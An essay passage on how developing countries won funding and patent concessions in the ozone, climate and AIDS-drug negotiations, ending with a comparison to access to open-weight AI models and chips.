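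Developing countries have demanded technology and money in exchange for accepting rules before, and were most successful in the talks on the ozone layer. China and India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy ozone, because it did not cover the cost of switching to substitutes. Both had large populations about to buy refrigerators, so the treaty could not work without them. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both did. The amended treaty also states that developing countries' compliance will depend on receiving the money and technology.

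Technology proved harder to get than money. Indian firms wanted to make HFC-134a, a leading substitute for CFCs, but the foreign patent holders would license it only at a very high price, so India had to develop its own process.

The 1992 climate convention contains a similar clause, but its results have been weaker. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that amount in 2022, and more than two thirds of the public money that year was in loans. Developing countries also won a new fund for loss and damage from climate change in 2022, after they held together as a bloc and the European Union dropped its opposition. Early pledges to the fund came to well under $1 billion.

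Patent rules on medicines changed under pressure from several events in 2001. In February the Indian company Cipla offered AIDS drugs for $350 per patient a year, when brand-name versions had cost more than $10,000. In April, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over its medicines law. In October, during the anthrax attacks, the American government itself threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic. In November, World Trade Organization members declared in Doha that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health.

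The follow-up was much less useful. In 2003 the members agreed on a procedure that lets countries unable to make drugs import generic copies, but only Rwanda has used it. India and South Africa proposed a broad waiver for COVID-19 products in October 2020. The members did not agree on a waiver until June 2022, and it covered only vaccines, which were by then in surplus. Cheap AIDS drugs reached millions of people mainly because Indian factories could make them and foreign donors paid for them.

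Developing countries therefore got new rules when suppliers needed their participation, as with ozone, or when another supplier was ready to sell, as with AIDS drugs. In AI, open-weight models are the closest equivalent to Cipla's generic drugs, and they have spread without any change in the rules. Chips have no comparable alternative supplier, because a patent waiver would not help a country without a factory that can make them. Huawei might become one if it had chips to spare. Until then, the countries with the most bargaining power are those whose cooperation Washington needs to keep chips out of China, most of which can already pay.
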